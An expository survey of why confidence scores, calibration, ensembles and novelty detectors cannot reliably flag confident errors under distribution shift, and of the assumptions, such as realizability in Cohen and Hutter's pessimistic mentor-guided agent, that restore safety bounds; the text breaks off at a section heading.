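# Confident errors that uncertainty estimates cannot flag

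## Confident errors and the rule of asking for help when unsure

A confident error is a wrong prediction that a machine learning model makes with high confidence. Such errors matter most when the model is supposed to hand uncertain cases to a person. A classifier may label chest X-rays and pass the uncertain ones to a radiologist, or a robot may plan its movements and stop for instructions when its predictions look unreliable. Both depend on the model's estimate of how likely it is to be right. When that estimate is high but the prediction is wrong, the case never reaches the person who could have corrected the mistake.

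These arrangements follow a deferral rule. For each input *x*, the model produces a prediction *h*(*x*) and a confidence score *g*(*x*), which indicates how likely the prediction is to be right. The designer picks a deferral threshold *τ*. If *g*(*x*) ≥ *τ*, the system acts on its prediction. Otherwise it hands the case to a mentor, meaning a person or a trusted policy. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, credit this formulation to Chow in 1957 and to later work by El-Yaniv and colleagues. The most popular score is the largest probability the model assigns to any label. Raising *τ* sends more cases to the mentor, and the remaining cases should be safer for the system to act on, provided the score ranks cases in roughly the right order.

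*On the Benefits of Uncertainty Estimation for Species Classification* (2026) applies the rule of asking for help when unsure to diatoms, microscopic algae that biologists use in environmental monitoring. A threshold determines whether the software or a taxonomist names each specimen. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) treats the same idea as a goal, calling for systems that can tell when they are performing badly and then act cautiously or seek human input. It warns that on unfamiliar data, systems may "wrongly assume that their performance is good".

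### Calibration

A confidence threshold of 0.95 means little unless the model is calibrated. A model is calibrated on a given population if, for every *p*, predictions made with confidence *p* are right a fraction *p* of the time. Of 100 predictions at 0.8, about 80 should be right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, showed that the deep networks of their day had lost this property. On a standard set of small photographs, an old five-layer network had an average confidence close to its accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy. They considered the problem urgent because some systems need to defer to people when unsure. In health care, they wrote, control should pass to human doctors when a diagnostic network's confidence is low.

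Calibration is relative to a population, so a model can be calibrated on one hospital's patients but not on another's. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that calibration also constrains confidence only on average. A classifier that is right on 90% of films and gives every film a score of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores do not help in choosing which films to refer.

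### Known unknowns and confident errors

The usual terms for these failures come from *Beat the Machine* (2011), a study in which Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost paid people to find web pages that a classifier would misjudge. They borrowed the terms from Donald Rumsfeld. A known unknown is a wrong prediction made with low confidence, which a threshold can catch. An unknown unknown is a confident error, a wrong prediction made with high confidence. Attenberg and colleagues observed that the standard way to look for a model's mistakes is to have people label the cases where it is least certain, which finds known unknowns and avoids everything else. Aroyo and Paritosh (2021) illustrate this in *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* with a photo that a person checks only if the model is uncertain whether it shows a cat.

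In *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich (2017) uses "unknown unknowns" differently, to mean the aspects of the world that a system's models fail to capture. Such a gap may or may not lead to a mistake, whereas a confident error is a mistake on a particular case. The two are related, but the term "confident error" avoids the ambiguity.

A model can be wrong with high confidence when it relies on a spurious feature, one that goes with the label in the training data but does not determine it. Relying on such a feature is called a shortcut. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which the training images show black dogs and white or brown cats. Nose shape and whiskers would separate the two animals, but colour also separates them perfectly in these images, so nothing in the training data penalises a model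 that uses colour alone. Such a model labels a white dog as a cat with high confidence.

The model gets all the white dogs wrong. A group of similar inputs like this, on which a model is systematically and confidently wrong, is called a blind spot. Attenberg and colleagues found some evidence that confident errors cluster this way, because the mistakes their workers found looked more like whole neglected areas than isolated oddities. Lakkaraju and colleagues assume that errors cluster, and add that without this assumption, and without features that distinguish the clusters, no search could do better than looking at random.

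### An example with 10,000 chest films

Suppose a hospital runs 10,000 chest films through a classifier with a deferral threshold of 0.95. (All the numbers are invented.) The system accepts 8,000 films, and a radiologist reads the other 2,000. Every accepted film has a score of at least 0.95, so if the classifier is calibrated on films like these, the expected number of errors among them is at most 5% of 8,000, or 400. The hospital decides that this is acceptable.

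Now suppose 500 of the accepted films come from a patient subgroup absent from the calibration data, and the classifier misreads 60% of those films. Calibration still holds for the other 7,500 films, so up to 375 of them could be misread. The subgroup adds 300 errors, which brings the possible total to 675, or 8.4% of accepted films, when the hospital expected at most 5%. The radiologist sees none of the 300 misread subgroup films because they all scored 0.95 or more, and an audit of the 2,000 referred films would miss them for the same reason.

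If the radiologist would have read 280 of the 300 correctly, those 280 are deference failures, cases in which the system acts alone and errs although the mentor would have been right. The radiologist would have misread the other 20 too. Deference failures are the right measure of the harm the rule causes, because asking would have prevented only those errors.

Better calibration data would help the hospital less than one might hope. Suppose the developers add the subgroup in its true proportion and recalibrate, and the system again accepts 8,000 films, including the 500 from the subgroup. The ceiling of 400 errors now holds for the total, but 300 of those errors may still fall on the subgroup. The guarantee for the whole population therefore allows a 60% error rate on the subgroup. Calibration alone does not rule out gaps that large, so whether real chest-film classifiers have them must be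 measured.

### Unfamiliar cases and epistemic uncertainty

The missing subgroup is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is used on. Researchers commonly distinguish three kinds. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answers do not, as when cloud drifts across a satellite image. In semantic shift, new kinds of thing appear. In concept drift, the relation between input and answer changes.

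Even covariate shift can disable the deferral rule. Lehmann and colleagues put simple classifiers on top of 16 pretrained image encoders and tested them on satellite and aerial pictures with simulated cloud, motion blur and sensor noise. On clean pictures, withholding the least confident 10% of predictions raised accuracy on the remainder. This benefit disappeared as the corruption grew, and for the most overconfident encoders, withholding predictions lowered accuracy. At the heaviest cloud setting, mean accuracy was 0.15, yet the classifiers still accepted nearly every picture. Averaged over the encoders, about 9.9% of test samples were confidently misclassified and had internal representations that the corruption had substantially altered. The corruptions were artificial and the encoders frozen, so the percentages may not carry over to other systems, though the mechanism probably does.

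A natural reply is that the hospital and the satellite analysts used the wrong score. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) distinguishes uncertainty that comes from randomness, as in a coin flip, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. Someone who does not speak Swahili may give even odds on whether "kichwa" means head or tail, as they would for a coin flip, but a dictionary would settle the question. Perhaps, then, a system should defer when its epistemic uncertainty is high, even if it assigns its top prediction a high probability. Engineers often estimate epistemic uncertainty by training several models on the same data and measuring how much they disagree, because models are expected to disagree more where the data is less informative.

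Comparing different models' answers can expose some errors that questioning a single model would miss. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) examines answers that a language model gives consistently when asked repeatedly, and reports that other models disagree more, on average, with the wrong ones than with the right ones.

But the models in an ensemble can all lack the same information. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives a minimal example. Inputs are of two types, 0 and 1. All the training examples are of type 0, and their labels are coin flips. For type 1, the label equals a hidden bit that has no effect on type 0. No number of type 0 examples can reduce the epistemic uncertainty about that bit, though a single type 1 example would remove it. Young proves that when training brings every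 model in the ensemble to the same optimal solution, their disagreement falls to zero but the uncertainty doesn't change. When many solutions fit the data exactly, the disagreement reflects the random values from which training started.

Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, found a similar problem in a simulated robot that pushes a block across a surface. Three learned predictors forecast the result of each push, and their disagreement served as the warning signal. When the floor turned slippery partway through a run, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its normal level, while disagreement fell to 0.77 times its normal level. The signal flagged 2% of these runs, fewer than the 5% that its false-alarm setting allowed on an unchanged floor. A change of lighting, which did not affect the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction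 did. Khan and Šiljak conclude that the predictors ignored how the block had responded to earlier pushes, which would have shown that the floor had changed. One simulated task with three predictors is too little evidence to establish how common this problem is, but it shows that this type of alarm can fail when it is needed. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) finds that repeated answers from a language model give similarly little warning when the model lacks a definition it needs.

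### Noise, attack and miscalibration

The 375 errors on ordinary films in the hospital example also meet the bare definition of confident errors, but the scores already accounted for them. Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, object that earlier searches treated such expected errors as discoveries, even though 20% of predictions made at 0.8 confidence should be wrong. They divide the number of errors found by the number that the scores predict, which is the sum of (1 − confidence) over the cases examined. A ratio of one means that the scores predicted the number of errors correctly. For the 500 subgroup films, the scores predict at most 25 errors and there are 300, so the ratio is at least 12.

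Part of the expected error is noise. Two patients may have indistinguishable films but different diseases, so even the best possible classifier will misread one. Rabanser and Papernot treat this noise as the irreducible term in their breakdown of why deferral falls short of the ideal, separate from bad ranking and distribution shift. Referral does little for such cases, because a radiologist with only the same film would also have to guess.

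Deliberate attacks are a separate problem because someone has to construct the input. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reproduce a scathing film review that a classifier correctly marks as negative, but marks as positive when someone changes one "this" to "that". The white dog example needs no adversary, since an owner could take such a photo in the ordinary way. Aroyo and Paritosh limit their search to unmanipulated examples because these better reflect how a model fails in daily use.

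Miscalibration is the easiest to mistake for the real problem. If a classifier's scores are consistently too high, so that predictions at 0.95 are right only 85% of the time, temperature scaling is a simple fix. It divides the network's raw outputs by a single number, fitted on labelled data held back from training. Guo and colleagues found it surprisingly effective on most datasets. Films that inflated scores had kept above the threshold then drop below it and go to the radiologist. However, the method assumes that the held-back data and the later cases come from the same distribution.

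Rescaling cannot tell apart two films with the same score. If an ordinary film and a film from the missing subgroup both score 0.97, any function of the score alone gives both the same new score. Rabanser and Papernot show more generally that a rescaling that preserves the order of the scores leaves the accepted set unchanged for any given share of cases accepted. Temperature scaling can reorder cases a little when there are many classes, but in their tests on images it improved calibration and barely changed the distance from ideal deferral. Ensembles of five networks, which do reorder cases, reduced that distance the most. Under distribution shift, even the calibration benefit can vanish. Lehmann and colleagues fitted the temperature on clean pictures, and for encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial imagery, the average gap between confidence and accuracy under moderate cloud went from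 0.400 to 0.403 after scaling. Bennette and colleagues rescaled their classifiers before searching for errors, so that any errors they found would be systematic.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Different kinds of evidence about how badly the deferral rule can fail support different conclusions. A proof can establish that inputs and confidence scores alone cannot bound the error rate, or that they can under some added assumption, but it cannot establish how often the bad case arises. Experiments that plant a spurious feature in the training data can show cause and effect, because the experimenter knows exactly which distinction the model never saw, but the experimenter also chose how strong to make that feature. Searches for confident errors, whether by people or algorithms, show that the errors exist and what they look like. Their success rate is not the model's error rate,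 because they look where errors are most likely. Measuring the error rate requires taking a random sample of the cases the system accepted in use, such as in a hospital or on the road, and finding out the right answers. The result applies only to the population sampled.

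## Why inputs and confidence scores cannot bound the error rate

Suppose a classifier labels photographed berries as edible or poisonous. In its training data, every edible berry is red and round, and every poisonous one is green and oval. The classifier learns to use colour, and it gives every prediction a confidence score of 0.98. It then classifies 1,000 new berries, 900 of the two familiar kinds and 100 that are red and oval. With a deferral threshold of 0.95, it accepts all 1,000 predictions, including its labelling of the red oval berries as edible.

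The classifier could be in either of two worlds. In the first, colour determines whether a berry is edible, and the classifier makes no mistakes. In the second, shape determines it, so the 100 red oval berries are poisonous and the error rate is 10%. The training data is the same in both worlds because colour and shape were perfectly correlated in it. The new photographs, the classifier and its scores are also the same. Any calculation that uses only these things must therefore give the same answer in both worlds. An estimate of 0% is right in the first world but wrong in the second, and an estimate of 5% is wrong in both. A guaranteed upper bound must be at least 10%, even in the first world, where the true rate is zero.

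Even a million more photographs would show only what share of berries are red and oval, not whether those berries are safe to eat. Randomising the answers would not help either, because a rule that tosses coins gives each answer with the same probability in both worlds. The 10% ceiling on the error rate holds only if one of these two worlds is the real one. If the new berries come from a place where even the familiar kinds might have the opposite properties, the classifier could be wrong about all 1,000, and the only safe bound is 100%.

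A system could still be safe in both original worlds by asking a botanist about the red oval berries. That takes 100 questions, all unnecessary in the first world. But the confidence threshold cannot separate those berries from the rest, since they all score 0.98, and no rule can make the system ask about them only in the world where asking helps.

### The formal versions

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general limit on estimating accuracy without labels for the new inputs. Suppose we know the training distribution of inputs and labels, *p*ₛ(*x*, *y*), and the distribution of new inputs, *p*ₜ(*x*), perfectly. We can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new inputs if and only if this knowledge, together with our assumptions about the shift, leaves a single possibility for *p*ₜ(*y*|*x*),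 the probability of each label given a new input. Determining the accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best possible classifier. It follows that no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift.

Suppose half the patients in the training data have an illness, and that 90% of the ill and 30% of the healthy have a cough. A classifier that labels every patient with a cough as ill, and everyone else as healthy, is wrong about 20% of these patients. In a new clinic, 78% of patients cough. The clinic may attract people with coughs, while a patient with a cough is as likely to be ill as before. This is covariate shift, and the error rate is about 22%. Alternatively, there may be an outbreak, so that 80% of patients are ill, while the ill and the healthy each cough as often as before. This is label shift, a change in how common each label is, and the error rate is 14%. The training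 data and the share of patients who cough are the same in both cases, so a method that estimates the error rate from these alone cannot be right in both.

Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, quantify how much labelled data is needed to be safe in both worlds. They study classifiers that return a set of plausible labels and require that, for every class, the set contains the true label at least 1 − *α* of the time. A classifier that always returns every label meets this requirement without any labelled data, much as a system that defers every case never errs. The difficulty is keeping the sets small.

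The proof uses two separate regions of inputs, A and B, and two possible worlds. In the first world, a class occurs only in B. In the second, it also includes every input in A. The labelled training data and the new inputs are the same in both worlds, so a rule that gets no new labels must behave the same way in both. To meet its requirement in the second world, the rule has to list the class for most inputs in A, but in the first world all of those entries are wrong. Suppose A holds 20% of the new inputs and, in the second world, 80% of the class's cases. A rule that must list the class for at least 90% of its cases then has to list it for at least 87.5% of the inputs in A. In the first world, this adds an average of at least 0.175 needless labels per input.

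Labels from the new setting remove the ambiguity. Han and colleagues show that the number of labels needed to set accurate thresholds grows as *Kε*⁻² log *K*, where *K* is the number of classes and *ε* the tolerated error in each threshold. Even a crude threshold requires a minimum number of labels. With 60 classes, a 90% requirement and 95% confidence, their procedure must list a class for every input until it has 74 labelled examples of that class.

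They also ran tests on real data with labels only from the old setting. They set thresholds on one collection of recorded human movements and applied them to a collection from different sensors. Sets designed to contain the right action 90% of the time did so about 50% of the time, and almost never for the worst class. Setting a separate threshold for each class made almost no difference. But when they moved from clip art to photographs of everyday objects, separate thresholds raised coverage of the worst class from 19% to 86%. The old thresholds alone could not show in advance whether this change would help.

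### When every model uses the same feature

As Young's example showed, models can agree while they all lack the same information. Likewise, in the berry example, five classifiers that all use colour agree about every red oval berry in both worlds, so their agreement is no evidence that colour is the right feature.

One method nevertheless estimates a model's error rate by training two copies from different random starting points and measuring how often they disagree on new inputs. Garg and colleagues tested it in a simulation with one feature that fully determined the label and one spurious feature. A classifier could be perfect by using only the first feature, but they note earlier work showing that training on finite data typically still leaves some weight on the spurious one. When they varied how often the spurious feature matched the label, the disagreement estimate became inaccurate.

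It also did badly on photographs of living things when the test images showed subgroups absent from training, comparable to new breeds within a known species. Its accuracy estimates were off by an average of 24 percentage points on these images, compared with 10 when the subgroups were the same. Garg and colleagues propose a method that does better. It finds the score threshold at which the share of held-out examples from the training distribution that fall below it equals the model's error rate on those examples. It then uses the share of new inputs below that threshold as the estimated error rate. Its estimates were off by an average of 4 points on familiar subgroups and 11 on new ones. The method is useful, but it still depends on the scores, and in the simulation Garg and colleagues could make it overestimate accuracy by narrowing the range of the reliable feature.

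### Why novelty detectors answer a different question

Red oval berries look different from anything in the training data, so the system might defer whatever looks unfamiliar. A novelty detector scores how unlike the training data an input is. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual detectors cannot do this reliably, because they are built from a classifier that has learned only to separate the familiar classes. Some detectors use the classifier's confidence, which reflects doubt about which familiar label applies. Others use its features, meaning its internal description of an input, and measure how far that description is from those of the training inputs. An input of an entirely new kind can still get a confident label and a description close to those of the training inputs.

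Feature-based detectors fail when novel and familiar inputs have indistinguishable features. This happens because training does not push a classifier to learn distinctions that its task doesn't require. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs, whose features overlapped heavily with those of the cats. A detector based on distance from the training classes had an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC is the probability that the detector ranks a random novel input as more novel than a random familiar one. Likewise, a berry classifier whose features record only colour has the same features for a red oval berry as for a red round one.

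These detectors can also fail when the features do contain the difference between novel and familiar images, because many irrelevant features obscure it. Across four networks, keeping only the directions that best separated a given novel set from the familiar images raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But finding those directions requires examples of the novel images, and the directions that helped with one novel set made detection worse on others.

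Larger models reduce the problem slowly. Li and colleagues estimated the best that any feature-based detector could achieve by training a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and novel images, although a real detector would not have the novel images to train on. With the largest network, pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier still had more than 5% error on a hard test. They call this error irreducible, but the figure applies only to linear separation, and a more flexible detector might do somewhat better.

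Confidence-based detectors also performed poorly. Across 14 image networks, they accepted over 60% of novel inputs on average when set to accept 95% of familiar ones, a common measure called FPR95. Using epistemic uncertainty instead did not solve the problem, and in one experiment detection got worse as familiar training data was added. The extra data reduced uncertainty about the model's parameters but did not make the novel inputs any more familiar.

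Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection, so they object only to relying on these detectors. Even a perfect novelty detector would not bound the error rate. In the first berry world, every alarm about a red oval berry is false. If red round berries became poisonous, the photographs would look the same, so the detector would raise no alarm.

### When a novelty detector can learn its task

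Fang, Li and colleagues proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that a detector trained only on familiar examples cannot, in general, approach the best possible performance as those examples accumulate if the familiar and novel distributions may overlap, so that the same input could come from either. Let *α* be the share of novel inputs in use. The detector never observes *α* in training, so it has one fixed error rate on familiar inputs and another on novel ones, and its overall error follows a straight line as *α* varies. With overlap, the best way to treat inputs that could come from either distribution depends on *α*, so the best achievable error follows a bent line, which the straight line cannot match at every *α*. The same group extended the impossibility results to AUROC in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) and again concluded that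 we should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

Detecting novel inputs can be impossible even when they never overlap with familiar ones. Suppose familiar inputs can fall anywhere between 0 and 1 except at a single point, and every novel input is that point. No matter how many familiar examples the detector has, almost every number it has not seen could be the novel one. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, used a family of such cases to disprove a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. They also proved that if non-overlap is the only assumption, no detector can guarantee an expected error rate below *α*(1 − *α*), where *α* is the share of inputs that are novel. This limit is 25% when half the inputs are novel.

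Stronger assumptions allow better guarantees. If novel inputs always lie more than a known distance *τ* from familiar ones, the detector can accept everything within *τ* of a training example. It then never accepts a novel input, and accepts more of the familiar region as examples accumulate. If the familiar region also has a known maximum size, one can calculate in advance how many examples suffice. Garov and Chaudhuri obtain similar guarantees without assuming this gap when the probability density of either kind of input changes only gradually.

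They suggest that practical detectors may succeed on benchmarks because the benchmark data has favourable properties like these. Relying on a detector in a new application requires assuming that the gap exists in the space where the detector measures distance. Familiar data alone cannot confirm this, and the cats and dogs experiment shows how the gap can vanish inside a network.

### Assumptions that restore a bound

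Both berry worlds satisfy covariate shift, since the right answer for a given berry is the same in training and in use. That assumption is therefore not enough by itself. Garg and colleagues pair it with overlap, the condition that every kind of input met in use also occurred in training. The berry worlds violate overlap because red oval berries never appeared in training. When both conditions hold, one can weight each labelled training case by *p*ₜ(*x*)/*p*ₛ(*x*), which is how many times more common that input is in use than in training. The weighted error rate then equals the error rate in use. Unlabelled inputs give some evidence about overlap, but someone must decide which differences count, since no two photographs are identical. It is harder to check whether the right answers have stayed the same. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) relies on covariate shift to estimate a model's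 error in a new population, and lists it among the assumptions that observable data cannot directly test.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) examines what a learner needs to assume about the two distributions. As *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) recounts, covariate shift is not enough, even if one classifier does well in both settings. The second berry world is an example, because the shape rule is right everywhere and the classifier still errs. Covariate shift is also not enough if the old and new inputs merely look similar to the classifiers under consideration. In both cases, the learner's error can exceed one half more often than not.

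Correcting for label shift requires assuming that each class looks the same as before and only the class proportions have changed. One can then reweight by *p*ₜ(*y*)/*p*ₛ(*y*), which can be estimated from unlabelled inputs. Data can sometimes refute this assumption. In the clinic example, 90% of the ill and 30% of the healthy cough, so any mixture of the two groups coughs at a rate between 30% and 90%, and a rate of 95% would rule out label shift. A rate of 78% is compatible with label shift but does not confirm it, since covariate shift could also produce that rate.

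A looser assumption, a bounded density ratio, requires that no combination of input and label is more than, say, twice as common in use as in training, so an error rate of 4% in training can rise to at most 8%. Unlabelled data can reveal a large ratio for the inputs, but not for their labels. For red oval berries the ratio is infinite. Han and colleagues name all three assumptions as ways around their impossibility result, and add that the observed data does not determine how far reality departs from them.

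Another family of bounds separates the quantities one can measure from those one has to assume. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) gives a version in which the error rate in use is at most the training error plus two terms. One is the discrepancy, which is the largest difference, over all rules in a chosen class, between how often a rule disagrees with the classifier on new inputs and how often it does so on training inputs. The other is the joint error *λ*, the lowest sum of training error and error in use that any single rule in the class achieves.

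In the berry example, suppose the class contains the colour rule and the shape rule. The training error is zero. The shape rule disagrees with the classifier on 10% of the new berries and on none of the training berries, so the discrepancy is 10%. In both worlds one of the two rules is always right, so *λ* is zero and the bound is 10%, the lowest that holds in both. But if edibility in the new berries depends on something else, *λ* may be large, and Stavropoulos notes that one cannot generally estimate it without labels from the new setting. Assuming that *λ* is small is close to assuming realizability, which means that the truth is among the hypotheses the learner considers.

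In testable learning with distribution shift, the learner examines the unlabelled new inputs and rejects the task if they fail its check. Otherwise, it returns a classifier with a guarantee. Stavropoulos tightens the guarantee by removing a term for the best achievable training error, but *λ* remains. Rejection therefore protects against visible changes in the inputs but not against a change in how labels relate to them.

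### The objection that worst cases are rare

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, agree that no bound is possible without assumptions, but they object to assuming the worst case, in which accuracy on new data would be exactly zero. They write that "the true labeling function is never worst-case," because nobody chose the true labels to defeat the classifier.

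Their alternative is to look for the most damaging explanation that is still simple. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the original on training inputs and to disagree with it as often as possible on new ones. The disagreement discrepancy is the second rate of disagreement minus the first:

Δ(*h*, *h*′) = (disagreement on new inputs) − (disagreement on training inputs)

If *h*′ were the true labelling, this discrepancy would equal the rise in *h*'s error in the new setting. So if the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true labelling, the new error is at most the training error plus the critic's discrepancy, plus an allowance for sampling. For the berries, the critic is the shape rule, and its discrepancy is 10%. At 99% confidence, the allowance is about 11 percentage points with 1,000 labelled training-side examples and 1,000 new inputs, and about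 3 with 10,000 of each. This procedure searches for a classifier that disagrees with *h*, whereas five ordinary classifiers might all have relied on colour.

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image datasets. When the critic worked from the original classifier's output scores, the bound held in 98.9% of cases. Four methods that estimate accuracy from confidence gave an error rate at or above the true value in only 12% to 30% of cases. An unbiased estimate would do so about half the time, so those methods systematically underestimated the error. However, the bound was off by 15 percentage points on average, compared with 7 for the most accurate of the four methods.

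The bound was less reliable, at 75%, for networks trained to make old and new inputs look alike internally. Such training discards information that the critic would need. Ordinary training could do the same by accident. If a network's features record only colour, no critic built on them can use shape, so the discrepancy is zero in both worlds even though the error in the second is 10%. The benchmark results suggest that such a complete loss is uncommon, but they cannot rule it out for a particular system. The large errors that Garg and colleagues found on new subgroups, and Han and colleagues found on new sensors, are reasons to take the possibility seriously.

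Rosenfeld and Garg offer a partial check of the assumption about the critic. When they restricted the critic too much, it trained noticeably more slowly, and they turned this pattern into a score that roughly tracks how tight the bound is. The score needs no new labels, but they describe it as imperfect. A full check needs new labels because, apart from sampling error, the assumption is equivalent to the bound itself.

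## Pessimistic agents and the assumption that the true world is among their models

A robot's mistake can ruin everything it does afterwards, whereas mislabelling one berry does not affect how a classifier labels the next. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example. In one world, action *a* gives a reward of 1 at every step, while taking action *b* even once leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the other, the actions are swapped. An agent that does not know which world it is in cannot find out safely, so every algorithm does badly in at least one of them. A mentor who knows where the trap is can show the agent the safe action.

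*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that learns from such a mentor. The agent asks for help less and less often, yet with high probability it never causes a new kind of disaster on its own, even one its designers could not have described. The proof assumes realizability, which here means that the true world is among those the agent considers.

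### How the agent chooses and when it asks

At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A world-model gives the probability of each possible observation and reward, given the action and everything that has happened so far. The agent starts with a countable collection of world-models and a prior weight *w*(*ν*) for each model *ν*, with the weights summing to one. After each step it multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave to the observation and reward it received, then rescales the weights to sum to one. These updated weights are the posterior.

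The agent then ranks the models by posterior weight and collects them from the top until their total weight exceeds *β*, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. This is the smallest set that covers a fraction *β* of the agent's belief. For each policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, the agent works out the value in every model in the set. The value is the expected future reward, with later rewards counting for less, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent follows the policy whose lowest value across the set is highest:

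*π*ᵝ = the policy *π* that maximises min *V*(*π*, *ν*) over the models *ν* in the set

In an invented example, a delivery robot can take its usual corridor or an untried shortcut. It has three world-models, with posterior weights of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. The corridor has a value of 0.6 in all three. The shortcut has a value of 0.9 in the most probable model, 0.2 in the next, and 0 in the least probable, where it ends in a stairwell. An agent that averages over its models values the shortcut at 0.824 and takes it. With *β* = 0.95, the pessimistic agent's set contains the two most probable models, so the shortcut's worst-case value is 0.2 and the robot takes the corridor.

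A purely pessimistic robot might never learn that the shortcut is safe, so the agent needs a mentor. It keeps a second posterior over mentor-models, which are policies that the mentor might be following, and updates it on the mentor's past choices. At each step it draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, weighted by their posteriors, and calculates the value *X* of following that mentor in that world. The mentor chooses the action if *X* > *Y* + *Z*, where *Y* is the agent's own worst-case value and *Z* is a random positive number. The mentor also chooses whenever *Y* = 0, because then every plan could be worthless.

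For the robot, *Y* is 0.6. If it draws the most probable world-model and a mentor-model that takes the shortcut, *X* is 0.9, so it asks only if *Z* is below 0.3, which happens 15% of the time when *Z* is spread evenly between 0 and 2. The larger the possible gain from the mentor's policy, the more likely the agent is to ask.

### What the theorems guarantee

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy is in the limit at least as high as the mentor's, and the probability that the agent asks the mentor for help goes to 0. They don't show how fast either happens, so the agent might need help for a very long time. The agent can also outperform its mentor. For example, if heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives 1/2, and the mentor chooses between them by flipping a fair coin, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

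The safety theorem concerns an event *E*, defined as a set of histories that each end with an action, such as those in which the robot has just entered a stairwell. Let *μ* be the true world. With probability at least

1 − (1 − *β*) / (*c*_E · *w*(*μ*))

the agent never causes *E* for the first time by its own choice. Here *c*_E is a positive constant that depends on the event. Either the mentor causes *E* first, or it never happens. If the mentor can be trusted to avoid *E*, the bound therefore limits the chance that *E* ever happens. Nobody has to tell the agent what *E* is.

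Serving a red oval berry without asking is an event of this kind. An agent that has never served one treats it as possibly disastrous, so it leaves the first one to the botanist, even if colour has predicted edibility perfectly so far. But the agent would be just as cautious about the first berry served on a Tuesday, and in principle about anything else not yet in its history. A lower *β* reduces this caution but also weakens the guarantee.

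### Why the agent avoids unprecedented events

The proof uses an imaginary world, *μ*_E, that is identical to the true world until *E* happens and gives zero reward forever after. The constant *c*_E is the ratio of the prior weight of *μ*_E to that of the true world, *w*(*μ*_E)/*w*(*μ*).

Until *E* happens, the two worlds give the same probability to everything the agent sees. Updating therefore multiplies both weights by the same factor, and their ratio stays at *c*_E. The agent cannot dismiss the disastrous version without also dismissing the true one, however long *E* does not happen.

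We still need to show that the true world keeps enough weight. If the agent's observations come from *μ*, the inverse of its posterior weight, 1/*w*(*μ*|history), does not rise on average. A positive quantity with this property has at most a 1/*c* chance of ever reaching *c* times its starting value. The posterior weight of the true world therefore has at most a 1/*c* chance of ever falling to *w*(*μ*)/*c*.

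Suppose *w*(*μ*) = 0.01 and *c*_E = 0.001. With probability at least 99%, the true world's weight stays above 0.0001, so the weight of *μ*_E stays above 10⁻⁷. The models that the agent leaves out of its set have a total weight below 1 − *β*. If 1 − *β* = 10⁻⁷, *μ*_E has more weight than all of them combined, so it must be in the set. Any plan that would cause *E* at the next step therefore has a worst-case value of 0. The agent prefers a plan with a positive worst-case value if there is one, and otherwise asks the mentor.

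A 1% bound on failure thus requires the agent to consider models covering 99.99999% of its belief. With *β* = 0.999999 the bound rises to 10%, and with *β* = 0.99999 it reaches 100%, which guarantees nothing.

Cohen and Hutter argue that a small *w*(*μ*) is less of a problem than it seems, because the mentor could act alone for a while and the agent could then use the resulting posterior as its new prior. If this raised *w*(*μ*) from 0.01 to 0.5, the agent could relax 1 − *β* to 5 × 10⁻⁶. But such training cannot raise *c*_E, since *μ* and *μ*_E make the same predictions until *E* happens.

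### Where the proof needs the truth to be included

The argument assumes realizability, so the true world must have positive prior weight. If *w*(*μ*) = 0, the bound divides by zero and puts no limit on the chance of disaster, whatever the value of *β*. The imaginary world *μ*_E must also be in the collection. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every world-model that a program can compute within certain limits on time and memory. If a program can recognise *E* slightly faster than those limits allow, then adding that check to a program for *μ* gives a program for *μ*_E that is still within them.

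The mentor's actual policy must also be among the mentor-models. The results on performance and on how often the agent asks use this assumption, but the proof of the safety bound does not.

### The same assumption in Kosoy's regret bound

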